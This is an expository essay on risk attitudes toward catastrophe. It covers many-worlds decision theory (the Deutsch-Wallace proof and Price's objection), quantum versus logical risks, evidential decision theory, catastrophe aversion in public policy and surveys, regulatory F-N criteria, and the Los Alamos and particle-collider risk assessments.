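The risk function nearly doubles the project's value when applied to the state of the world, because it gives extra weight to extinction, which the project makes slightly less likely overall. The same function makes the project's value negative when applied to her own contribution, because it gives extra weight to the chance that she will be the one who causes the disaster. The first value, 158, could also become negative if she assigned a large enough probability to a long and miserable future.

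## Weighing outcomes across possible futures and quantum branches

Someone who is cautious about the state of the world also has to decide how much that world includes. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, and different people see each result. If such an event settled the launch choice, success and catastrophe would both happen, to different people. A cautious person would then have to ask how good and bad outcomes should be distributed, as well as which is likely to happen.

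The word "branch" has two meanings here. In a decision tree, a branch is a possible future. Only one such future will happen, and its probability measures how confident we should be that it is the one. In quantum mechanics, a branch is part of the physical state of the universe. For example, a particle's spin, measured along a chosen direction, always comes out either up or down. Before the measurement, the particle can be in a superposition of the two,

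α|up⟩ + β|down⟩,

where the squared sizes of the amplitudes α and β add up to 1. According to the Born rule, which bears the name of the physicist Max Born, the measurement gives "up" with probability |α|². Textbooks usually add that one result then becomes real and the other disappears. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed leaving out this last step. The superposition then spreads to the measuring device and to the person who reads it, and the universe divides into branches where she sees "up" and branches where she sees "down". The two kinds of branch have practically no further influence on each other. This is the many-worlds interpretation, and the squared amplitude of a branch is its weight.

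Suppose that a quantum event decides whether a launch succeeds, and that success and failure have equal weight. On the many-worlds view, both happen. Humanity dies out in branches with half the total weight and lives ten times better in the rest, and anyone who knows the physics is certain of this total outcome. A person who disliked the launch because it might destroy everything must then ask whether the gains in some branches make up for the deaths in others. This seems similar to asking whether to enrich half a population by a policy that kills the other half, and many people who accept ordinary risks would reject such a policy.

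The usual argument for the Independence axiom is that we can ignore what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way, because it didn't happen. This argument is also weaker when both outcomes are real, on different quantum branches. The forum post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* questions whether the axiom makes sense when people are uncertain about where they are in the world rather than what the world is like. Someone who has made a quantum measurement but not yet looked at the result has this kind of uncertainty, because she doesn't know which result is on her branch.

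### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person who believes in many worlds should still bet as if branch weights were probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace turned this into a formal proof. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, considers an agent who knows the quantum state of her branch and chooses among acts. Each act leaves her successors, the later versions of her on different branches, with various rewards. A reward covers everything she cares about on a branch. Her preferences must form a consistent ranking, and four further axioms do most of the work:

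- Erasure: her successors can always wipe out every trace of how they came by a reward and keep only the reward.
- Branching indifference: she doesn't care whether a branch divides further if this changes nobody's reward.
- Diachronic consistency: if all her successors would prefer one continuation of an act to another, so does she.
- State supervenience: her preferences depend only on the physical state in which an act leaves her branch, not on how we describe the act.

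Suppose that "up" and "down" have equal weight. Act A gives a prize on "up" and act B gives it on "down". After either act, the agent's successors could erase the record of the spin. Branching indifference implies that they don't mind doing so, and diachronic consistency implies that she doesn't mind either. Once the record is gone, A and B leave the world in exactly the same state, with a prize on half the weight and none on the other half. State supervenience then implies that she must be indifferent between them.

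Extending the argument to unequal weights takes one more step. Suppose an act gives the prize on two thirds of the weight. The agent's successor who has the prize can make another measurement, which divides his branch into two with a third of the weight each. He is indifferent to this division, so the agent is too. There are now three branches of equal weight, two of them with a prize, and the first argument shows that it doesn't matter which two. So only the total weight on each reward matters.

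The rest of the proof measures utilities as in the holiday lottery, with branch weights in place of probabilities. Continuity axioms rule out rewards that are infinitely better or worse than others. The result is that she must rank acts by

EU = w₁u(r₁) + w₂u(r₂) + …,

where w₁ is the total weight on reward r₁, and so on.

Some people prefer branch counting, which gives every branch equal weight. Wallace shows that this conflicts with his axioms. Suppose an agent makes a measurement that gives a reward of utility r on "up" and nothing on "down". Under branch counting, the measurement is worth r/2. If her successor in the "up" branch then makes a second measurement that doesn't affect the rewards, two of the three branches have the reward, and the value rises to 2r/3. The agent would therefore want her successor to make the second measurement, though the successor has no reason to care about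 it. Wallace adds that quantum mechanics doesn't give a definite number of branches, since branching is continuous and we can divide it as finely as we like.

Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Wallace's doesn't imply risk neutrality in value. He remarks that it isn't irrational to refuse to trade a house for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning Microsoft. If a quantum event decides the launch, his theorem allows an agent to have any break-even risk.

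Critics have attacked even this more modest conclusion. Wilson, in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, divides them into two groups. Some think that many worlds leave nothing to be uncertain about, so the argument can't start, while others reject its premises. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, examines the proof's concepts and axioms and denies that it shows that following the Born rule is rational.

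Much of the dispute concerns diachronic consistency. Wallace defends it by arguing that people branch at least trillions of times a second, so anyone in general conflict with her successors could never carry out a plan. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, replies that nobody makes decisions trillions of times a second, and that people often have concerns they know their future selves won't share. Someone who follows the Born rule, for example, cares about the weights of her successors' branches, but her successors have no reason to care about those weights and probably don't know them.

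Finkelstein also imagines a Stoic who always expects to end up on the luckiest branch. Whatever he does, he will have all the money in the universe on some branch of tiny weight, so he thinks all acts are equally good. He satisfies every axiom, with a utility function that is the same for all rewards, even though he would rather receive a dollar than nothing. To exclude him, we need a further premise that connects the utility in the theorem with what a person wants. The launch choice has the same gap between utility and value.

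### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price (2008) thinks the argument fails. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, he points out that if all branches are real, a person can have a new kind of preference about the whole collection, including how evenly good and bad lives are distributed across it. Maximising the weighted sum is one such preference. Rationality governs how she pursues her aims, but in his view it can't require her to have that one.

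To illustrate this, he imagines losing his right leg in a shark attack at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to attach a copy of his left leg, and he accepts the small risks of the operation. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his entire body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. This makes him much less willing, and it doesn't reassure him to hear that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight.

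Price explains that in a single world he can ignore the version of himself who comes out of the operation badly, because the low probability expresses his confidence that this person won't exist. On the many-worlds view, the unlucky patient certainly exists, and his pain is real however small the weight of his branch. Price therefore asks why weight should matter morally at all. Hilary Greaves, who defends a version of Deutsch's approach, calls the weights a "caring measure", meaning how much a rational person should care about each branch. Price thinks this describes the conclusion without giving a reason for it.

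Greaves also replies that all the successors are the agent herself, so her decision is a matter of prudence, not justice between people. Price answers that decision theory has never depended on who will enjoy the results. If someone on her deathbed is dividing her help among a group of children and learns that she will be reincarnated as one of them, she may change her plans, but rationality doesn't require her to.

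The launch differs from enriching half a population and killing the rest, though. Everyone alive before the event has successors on both kinds of branch, in the same proportions. The launch sacrifices some people for others only if successors on different branches count as separate people with separate claims, which is the point in dispute.

Price's other examples vary in how strongly they support caring about distribution. A parent who leaves $1000 to each of seven children could instead leave $1100 to six of them and $1000 to the last. Nobody would be worse off, yet many people would think it unfair. But part of the unfairness is that the children belong to one family and one of them can feel slighted, and this has no clear counterpart between branches that never meet. Price's principle that we shouldn't seriously harm some successors to give others modest gains is harder to dismiss.

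Wallace answers that much of what Price wants needs no new theory. Someone troubled by suffering on unlucky branches can give bad outcomes a much lower utility and good ones a smaller bonus, and still maximise the weighted average. If utility is the square root of value, for example, she already refuses to launch when catastrophe has a weight above 68%. If Price instead holds that a dire harm is unacceptable however small its weight, he violates continuity, as a follower of maximin does in one world. A ban on causing disaster on any branch would also forbid every option, because some of Finkelstein's branches of minute weight will contain a disaster whatever anyone does.

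Lowering the utility of bad branches doesn't capture every preference, however. A person may care little about how good each branch is but a great deal about whether humanity survives on any of them. Her concern is then a curved function of the total weight of the branches where humanity survives, and adjusting each branch's utility separately can't reproduce it.

### Losing half the branches or risking all of them

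Suppose that one device will destroy humanity on half of the branch weight. Another will destroy it on every branch if some unknown fact holds, such as whether a distant digit of π is odd, and we are 50% confident that it does. Let w be the weight on which humanity survives. Someone whose concern is f(w) = √w evaluates the two devices as follows:

quantum device: √0.5 ≈ 0.71

unknown fact: 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

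An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who assigns a utility of 1 to survival and 0 to extinction gives both devices an expected utility of 0.5. The square-root person strongly prefers the quantum device and would choose it even if it destroyed humanity in branches with just under 75% of the total weight.

In the LessWrong discussion *quantum versus logical bombs*, a bomb has a nine-in-ten chance of going off. For someone who values survival by the square root of the surviving branches' weight, a 90% credence that everything will be destroyed is as bad as certainty that 99% of the branches, by weight, will be. One commenter compares this to a choice for a humanity spread over ten planets, which could either lose nine for certain or take a nine-in-ten risk of losing all ten. Another commenter would rather lose the nine, but is less sure about branches because people have little practice comparing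 multiverses.

The hesitation is reasonable. Survivors on one planet could resettle the other nine and preserve what their inhabitants had achieved, which is a good reason to value the last surviving planet more than the tenth. Because survivors on one quantum branch can do nothing for the others, the remaining reason to value the last branch more is the idea that it matters whether humanity continues somewhere, just as the last copy of a great book matters more than an additional one.

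Wallace's theorem doesn't by itself exclude the square-root person. It assumes that the agent knows the quantum state, and when the only outcomes are survival and extinction, ranking acts by √w gives the same order as ranking them by w. The two rankings can differ only when the agent is also ignorant of some fact, so to exclude her we have to extend diachronic consistency to such cases. We can do this by replacing Ann and Bob with two branches of equal weight, "up" and "down". Under one option, an unknown fact decides whether both branches survive or neither does. Under the other, it decides which one survives. People on each branch have an even chance of survival under both options, so if they care only about their own branch, they are indifferent. By diachronic consistency their common ancestor should be indifferent too, but the square-root person prefers the option in which one branch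 is certain to survive.

She can avoid the conflict if her successors share her concern for all the branches. But then a successor on "down" will prefer to die if "up" survives, so a branch she can never reach or observe will affect her choice. Because state supervenience forbids this, Price objects that the argument assumes from the start that only events on one's own branch matter. Anyone who thinks that lives in ancient Egypt are irrelevant to charitable decisions today will probably side with Wallace, but someone who thinks extinction is worse if nobody else exists anywhere has a reason to side with Price.

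### Why safety is mostly an unknown fact

The distinction changes the break-even risk in the launch choice. Suppose the total value of reality is the sum of the values on each branch, weighted by branch weight. The table compares a person whose utility is the square root of the value on each branch with one whose utility is the square root of the total.

| What decides the launch | Square root applied to each branch | Square root applied to the total |
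|---|---|---|
| A quantum event | 68% | 90% |
| An unknown fact | 68% | 68% |

If a quantum event determines the outcome, the total after launching is certain to be 10(1 − p), so the second person launches whenever this is above 1. Because the total is certain, her curve doesn't affect the choice, and she acts exactly like a risk-neutral person. If an unknown fact determines the outcome instead, the total will be either 10 or 0, and she is as cautious as she would be in a single world.

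Most of our uncertainty about a new technology is of this second kind. Whether a modified virus can spread between people, or whether a method of controlling a machine works, depends on the laws of nature and on the design. Both are the same on nearly every branch where people launch that design. An engineer who puts the risk at 50% is usually describing her ignorance, not predicting that the launch would fail on half of the branch weight.

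Chance does play some part, because accidents also depend on the weather, a worn component or who is on duty. Wallace notes that chaotic systems, which magnify tiny differences, are probably the main source of branching, so these details vary between branches. Suppose the engineer is 50% confident that the design is sound, in which case it destroys humanity on 2% of the weight, and otherwise expects it to do so on 98%. The overall risk is still 50%. The square-root concern for surviving weight gives this launch

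0.5 × √0.98 + 0.5 × √0.02 ≈ 0.57,

much closer to the 0.5 for a pure unknown fact than to the 0.71 for a pure quantum event. A person can't call a 50% risk acceptable because "half the worlds will survive" unless she has evidence that the failures really would be spread across branches in this way.

### When one choice affects only a little of the total

A defender of risk neutrality can answer that no choice affects more than a tiny part of reality. Most of the branch weight separated from ours long ago, and nothing we do can change what happens there. Let W be the weight on which humanity survives elsewhere. As with a small donor's gift, even a sharply curved concern for the whole is nearly a straight line over the short stretch that depends on us. Suppose humanity survives on half of the total weight whatever we do, and the two devices threaten a further 1%. A person with square-root concern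 will now choose the quantum device over the unknown fact only if it destroys less than 50.1% of the threatened weight, compared with 75% when everything was at stake. (Machina's result extends this to smooth preferences over branch weights that violate the Independence axiom.)

If she cares about total value, the argument goes further and makes her nearly risk-neutral about C, S and G on her own branches. Tarsney's argument needed a great deal of value that the launch couldn't affect, and there seemed to be too little of it for someone who cares only about humanity's future. The many-worlds view supplies that value, because humanity also lives on other branches. This would bring her close to the 90% figure even when an unknown fact decides how the launch turns out.

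The reply doesn't help someone who applies the square root to each branch separately, because the distance from C to G on each branch is unchanged, so her break-even risk stays at 68%. It also requires that humanity survive elsewhere. If W is zero, the square-root person again treats a 50% credence in losing everything as equal to a certain loss of 75%, even if our branches make up only a millionth of the total. The reply therefore depends on how much weight is at stake relative to how much is safe.

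### Similar people who choose alike

The assumption that nothing else depends on the choice may also be wrong. On many branches that separated from ours recently, people much like us are considering the same launch with the same evidence. If we decide to launch, they probably do too. In *quantum versus logical bombs*, one participant objects that a single branch hardly matters among so many, and another answers that if people on every branch reasoned this way, they would all make poor decisions.

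Whether this should affect the choice depends on a dispute about probability. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what we should expect if we learned that we had chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential theorists take only the closed box because people who do so nearly always find the million.

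An evidential theorist treats their own choice as evidence that many similar agents choose the same way. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, uses this to argue for risk neutrality. Suppose you can save one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. A cautious person saves the one. But if a vast number of similar agents elsewhere choose as you do, you are in effect choosing between a vast number of certain rescues and a vast number of spins, and by the law of large numbers the spins will almost certainly save more people. If utility is the square root of the number saved, a thousand spins are better than a thousand certain rescues. With linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p², it takes about 17,000 spins.

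This argument relies on each wheel turning independently. Wilkinson raises the possibility that outcomes elsewhere depend on ours, and with a new technology they often will. If a flaw in the design makes the launch fatal here, it's fatal for everyone who launches the same design. A million such launches are one gamble with a million times the stakes, so the law of large numbers gives no protection.

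We can measure how much this matters for someone whose utility is the square root of total value. For the table, we assume that some share of all value in reality depends on people who will choose as she does and whose launches succeed or fail together, and that nothing they do affects the rest.

| Share of all value that depends on the shared choice | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 88% |
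| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 68% |

The objection is therefore correct, but it has little effect unless the similar agents control a large share of what she cares about. That is unlikely if she cares about all intelligent life, but the share could be large if she cares about humans and counts only branches where people reach the same technology with similar knowledge.

A causal theorist can't ignore these other people either. She takes their choices as given, but she may expect many of them to launch. If they do and the technology is unsafe, little will remain elsewhere, so survival on her own branches is worth more, just as a pound does more good after a crash ruins other donors. Suppose the total elsewhere will be 10 if the technology is safe and 0.1 if it isn't, in units that dwarf her own stake. With square-root utility, an extra unit is worth ten times as much in the unsafe case. The break-even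 risk p solves 9(1 − p) = 10p and is 47%, well below the 68% for a person whose choice determines the whole outcome.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should act on the evidential one, even if she has considerably more confidence in the causal one. They think she should hedge between the theories according to what is at stake under each, and more is at stake under the evidential theory if her choice is evidence about the choices of many others.

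### Splitting the timeline as a hedge

Several proposals on internet forums apply the idea that how much we care about a set of branches need not be proportional to its weight. One is to make major decisions with a quantum random number generator. Suppose humanity must choose between two policies, exactly one of which is fatal, and we have no idea which. If every branch adopts the same policy, there is a 50% chance that nobody survives anywhere. If the generator decides, each policy is followed in half of the branches by weight, so humanity is certain to survive in half of them.

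The expected surviving weight is 50% in both cases, and nobody who lives through the decision is any safer. A risk-neutral person gains nothing from the coin, while for someone with square-root concern the value again rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The coin also makes it certain that humanity dies out on branches with half of the total weight. People who agree with Price that benefits on one branch don't make harm on another acceptable may well count this against the coin.

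The hedge would also have to change something that determines survival. Using a quantum coin to choose a house's colour would create branches with different coloured houses, but a fatal technology would be equally fatal in all of them. Branches also differ without a deliberate coin toss. Random molecular motion influences how genes combine at conception, so branches that separated centuries ago already contain different people, who will often have adopted different policies. An additional coin toss makes an important difference only if nearly every branch that matters would otherwise make the same decision.

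A related proposal applies the idea to moral uncertainty. Someone who is 51% confident in one moral theory and 49% confident in its rival could toss a quantum coin and follow each theory in half of her branches. She can usually do better with a compromise within one world, such as the act with the highest average score across the theories, weighted by her confidence in each. The coin has a special advantage only if she cares about each theory being followed somewhere, and each is probably already followed in some other branch.

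Wallace discusses a similar wish, which he credits to the philosopher Adam Elga. A student prefers physics to history but likes the idea of letting a coin toss decide, so that she studies physics on one branch and history on the other. Wallace asks what would stop the successor assigned history from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't harm her counterpart. If she would switch, the plan violates diachronic consistency. If she wouldn't, because she likes having let the coin decide, then history after a coin toss is a better reward for her than physics without one, and ordinary expected utility can represent her choice.

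A government that splits the timeline faces the same temptation to switch, with far more at stake, if it thinks one policy is safer. Suppose it is 60% confident that the first policy is the safe one and 40% confident in the second. With square-root concern, the best plan is to follow the first policy on about 69% of the weight and the second on 31%. Compared with following the first policy on every branch, this raises the score from 0.60 to 0.72 but lowers expected surviving weight from 60% to 54%, so each citizen's risk of dying in the catastrophe rises from 40% to 46%. On the branches where the coin selects the second policy, officials would have to carry out a policy they think has a 60% chance of killing everyone they can ever meet, for the sake of people on other branches whom they can neither help nor observe.

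## Whether public decisions should give extra weight to large disasters

A government deciding how to run railways or where to allow chemical plants may have to choose between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. Suppose one policy is certain to kill 100 of a town's 10,000 residents, while another has a 1% chance of killing all 10,000. The expected number of deaths is 100 either way. Someone who prefers the certain 100 deaths is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the gamble is catastrophe accepting, and someone who finds the two policies equally bad is risk neutral in lives. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion more generally as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average.

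Standard cost-benefit analysis is risk-neutral. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum of money per life. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote, so avoiding the 100 deaths expected under either policy would be worth $800 million.

Harsanyi's premises also support neutrality if the 100 victims are chosen at random, because every resident then has a 1% risk of death under either policy. A catastrophe-averse official needs a reason beyond what happens to each resident.

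### When it matters that people die together

There can be reasons to consider more than the expected number of deaths, but they don't always count against the larger disaster. Rheinberger and Treich recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but Schelling thought the family should fly together. By contrast, the President and Vice President of the United States travel separately, because the country could not easily replace both at once.

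The difference in both examples is what happens to the survivors. A risk-neutral person can include grief and the loss of leadership in the value of each outcome, then average as usual. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the certain loss of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two thirds of the American population. He thinks the larger loss would be much more than a million times worse for society than the smaller one. If he is right, and the reason is that so large a loss would also wreck the survivors' lives, even a risk-neutral person should give priority to preventing it.

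Extinction would prevent all later human lives. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asks whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did and the planet remained habitable. The immediate death tolls are nearly the same, so people who answer yes probably place a high value on future lives. Kent crudely estimates that if ten billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, 10^17 people will live, which is ten million times the number alive at any one time. Someone who counts all these lives equally can be risk neutral and still consider extinction ten million times as bad as its immediate death toll.

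An expected-utility maximiser will give up only a limited amount to prevent a catastrophe, however bad it is. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) calculate the largest share of its utility that a society may sacrifice to do so, and find that this share is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe. For example, if catastrophe has a utility of 0, a society may give up at most 1% of its utility to remove a 1% risk, and at most a millionth to remove a one-in-a-million risk. It may give up much more if the utility of catastrophe is far below zero.

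### Fair risks and large disasters

Many people also want to spread risks fairly. If a factory must endanger someone, it seems better for two neighbours to each bear a moderate risk than for one to bear nearly all of it. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference conflicts with catastrophe aversion, because a utility function over the number of deaths that favours equal risks must also favour gambling on the number of deaths.

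Two people are enough to show why. Suppose Ann has a risk p₁ of dying and Bob has an independent risk p₂. Both die with probability p₁p₂. If u(k) is the utility of k deaths, then

EU = (1 − p₁ − p₂)u(0) + (p₁ + p₂)u(1) + p₁p₂[u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

Shifting some risk from Ann to Bob leaves p₁ + p₂ unchanged, so only the last term changes. For a given sum, the product p₁p₂ is largest when the risks are equal. If someone always prefers more equal risks, the number in the square brackets must therefore be positive, which means that u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1). That person would rather take an even chance of no deaths or two deaths than accept one death for certain.

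Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this proof requires the risks to be independent. The table shows how the number of deaths depends on the connection between Ann's risk and Bob's.

| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
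| Independent risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Shared risk | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Opposed risks | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Ann and Bob face a shared risk if they ride in the same car, and opposed risks if they draw lots for the only dose of a medicine. Drawing lots gives them equal chances without changing the number of deaths. If their risks are independent, giving them equal chances makes it possible that both die, and a shared risk makes that even more likely.

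Equalizing people's risks can even make the larger disaster less likely. Bernard and colleagues start with two people who face independent risks of death of 50% and 25%, which give a 12.5% chance that both die. If both risks are changed to 37.5%, that chance rises to 14.1% if they remain independent and to 37.5% if the two people can only live or die together, but it falls to zero if one person's death rules out the other's. Equalizing risks therefore conflicts with avoiding larger disasters when the hazards are separate, as with road accidents, but whether it does so for a danger that threatens everyone together depends on how the risks are linked.

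Keeney's result also depends on measuring outcomes only by the number of deaths. By that measure, drawing lots for the medicine is no better than letting Ann die, because one person dies either way. Yet most people would surely find drawing lots fairer. If fairness matters in itself, someone can prefer equal risks for that reason and still dislike large disasters.

Valuing fair chances, however, conflicts with State Dominance, the principle that an option can't be better overall if it is no better in any possible state of the world. Whichever way the lot falls, one person dies, and an impartial observer would find each result exactly as bad as Ann's death. The principle therefore implies that drawing lots is no better than an option in which Ann is certain to die. The philosopher Stefansson accepts that a preference for equal chances violates State Dominance, but argues that we should reject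 the principle because it prevents a planner from properly respecting people's preferences. Rejecting it also means giving up part of the case for expected utility.

### What people choose in surveys

Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975, for instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed more willing to accept many small accidents than a few severe ones that did less harm in total. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 results and found more evidence against this view than for it. Thirteen results point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion, and three are mixed.

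In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott put Keeney's dilemma to 118 people. Should society sacrifice one unidentified member of a group of 100 to save the other 99, or expose each of the 100 to an independent 1% risk of death? The independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. One hundred of the 118 chose the sacrifice, the catastrophe-averse answer. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

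Keller and Sarin also asked their participants to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders, 50 from the north and 50 from the south. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with a 15% risk. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because the number of deaths has a higher variance with equal doses. But the variance is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 when the northerners get all the serum, a difference that no participant is likely to have noticed. The result is much better evidence that people care about fairness than that they accept large disasters.

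People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when the same outcomes were described as deaths. James Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option. Anyone who wants to base policy on these answers has to decide which description best reveals what people want.

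Other studies described losses only in deaths. Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of lives at stake between 100 and 100,000, and at least 70% of participants preferred the gamble to a certain loss, whatever the number. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce accidents that kill one person, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered the expected number of deaths by 10%.

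Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Since the total is the same in both cases, the question measures how people feel about deaths that happen together, not whether they would gamble on the total number of deaths.

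The type of hazard and the respondent's job also make a difference. In a study of road accidents, Christoph Rheinberger assumed that an accident with d deaths is as bad as d^γ separate deaths. If γ is above 1, large accidents count for more than their death toll. He estimated γ at 0.84, so an accident that kills six people counts as about 4.5 single deaths. Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths. Twenty-two senior French administrators were also strongly averse, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their duties. In Sweden, members of the public gave priority to preventing frequent accidents with one death. About 40% of administrators agreed, another 40% favoured preventing large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

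More recent experiments also found a willingness to gamble. For example, *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* (2018) reports that people tended to choose risky rescues in imaginary fires, air crashes and marine accidents.

All these studies used hypothetical choices, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths, which limits their value as a guide to policy. Some answers may also reflect people's difficulty in feeling that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100. The surveys undermine the claim that the public demands extra protection against large accidents, but they provide little evidence about what people would accept when everyone's life is at stake.

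### How regulators encode the choice

Several European countries nevertheless write an attitude to large accidents into their safety rules. Their regulators draw a chart with the number of deaths, N, on one axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, F, on the other. A site is tolerable if its frequencies stay below the line

F = K/N^γ,

where K sets the general level of strictness. With γ = 1, the permitted frequency falls in simple proportion to the number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich interpret any γ above 1 as catastrophe aversion. The Dutch criterion uses γ = 2, so that accidents ten times as large must be 100 times as rare.

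To compare the two slopes, suppose that both lines permit accidents with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years. (This starting point is an illustration, not any country's limit.)

| Deaths | Permitted frequency, γ = 1 | Permitted frequency, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 million years | once in 100 million years |

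A plant that would kill 100 people once in 2 million years and one that would kill 1,000 people once in 20 million years would both cause an average of one death every 20,000 years. With γ = 1 both plants pass, but with γ = 2 only the plant with the smaller accident does.

Even a line with γ = 1 isn't risk-neutral, because a site fails if it crosses the line at any single point. A plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people once in 900,000 years fails, although it causes an average of 0.0011 deaths a year. Another plant might have accidents of 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, with frequencies 10% below the line at each point. It passes, although it causes an average of 0.0025 deaths a year, more than twice as many.

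A regulator could avoid this by giving each accident a weight of d^γ and limiting the expected total. With γ = 2, the certain loss of 100 people in the opening example scores 10,000, while the 1% chance of losing 10,000 scores 1,000,000, so the gamble counts as 100 times as bad. This rule considers all possible accidents together, but someone still has to justify the exponent. Rheinberger and Treich complain that such tolerability criteria have little theoretical basis. In practice, regulators use them to exclude some options and then apply cost-benefit analysis to the rest.

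### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists at Los Alamos had no such line when they considered whether an atomic bomb might set off an unstoppable chain reaction in the air or the oceans. In a 1959 magazine interview, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, had told her he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

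Kent doubts that any such calculation existed. In the Los Alamos report on the question, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argue from established physics that a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air should not be expected. They concede a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommend further work. But the report contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the project, about the question through an intermediary. Bethe called the figure far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up.

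Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he made the statement and thought a risk of about three in a million just tolerable in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected toll was about 7,000 deaths. Far more people died on an average day of the Second World War. A risk-neutral person who counted only the living could therefore have accepted the risk to end the war a day sooner. But if we count Kent's 10^17 future lives, the expected loss is 300 billion lives, and only an effect on humanity's long-run future could outweigh it.

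### The collider reviews

A similar question arose in 1999, before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons to think this impossible and looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions.

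One group, led by Wit Busza, reasoned from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years. Depending on the assumptions, its revised limits on the risk over the collider's ten-year life ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion. The other group, led by Arnon Dar, used the observed rate of exploding stars and got a main limit of two in 100 million. Dar's group concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow, because if the risk were as high as the limit allows, running the collider for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

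Kent mainly criticizes both groups for judging these limits by their probability alone. With six billion people alive, a risk of two in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 means 60,000. Kent thinks no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit of two in 100 million could not by itself show that the collider was safe. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the review panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population. But risk neutrality in lives requires only that multiplication, and unlike the ruin-based precautionary principle, it doesn't have to assume that any harm is infinite.

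Kent assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death, so he needs to exclude catastrophe acceptance. Many survey participants would deny this assumption. The table shows how much it matters by using Rheinberger's formula to convert a two in 100 million risk of killing six billion people into an equally bad number of separate deaths.

| Exponent γ | Equally bad number of separate deaths |
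|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3 |
| 1 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 720 billion |

An exponent that makes a modest difference for a road accident or a chemical plant therefore determines the answer for a global disaster. A survey about six deaths or a rule for industrial sites can't establish which exponent is right at this scale.

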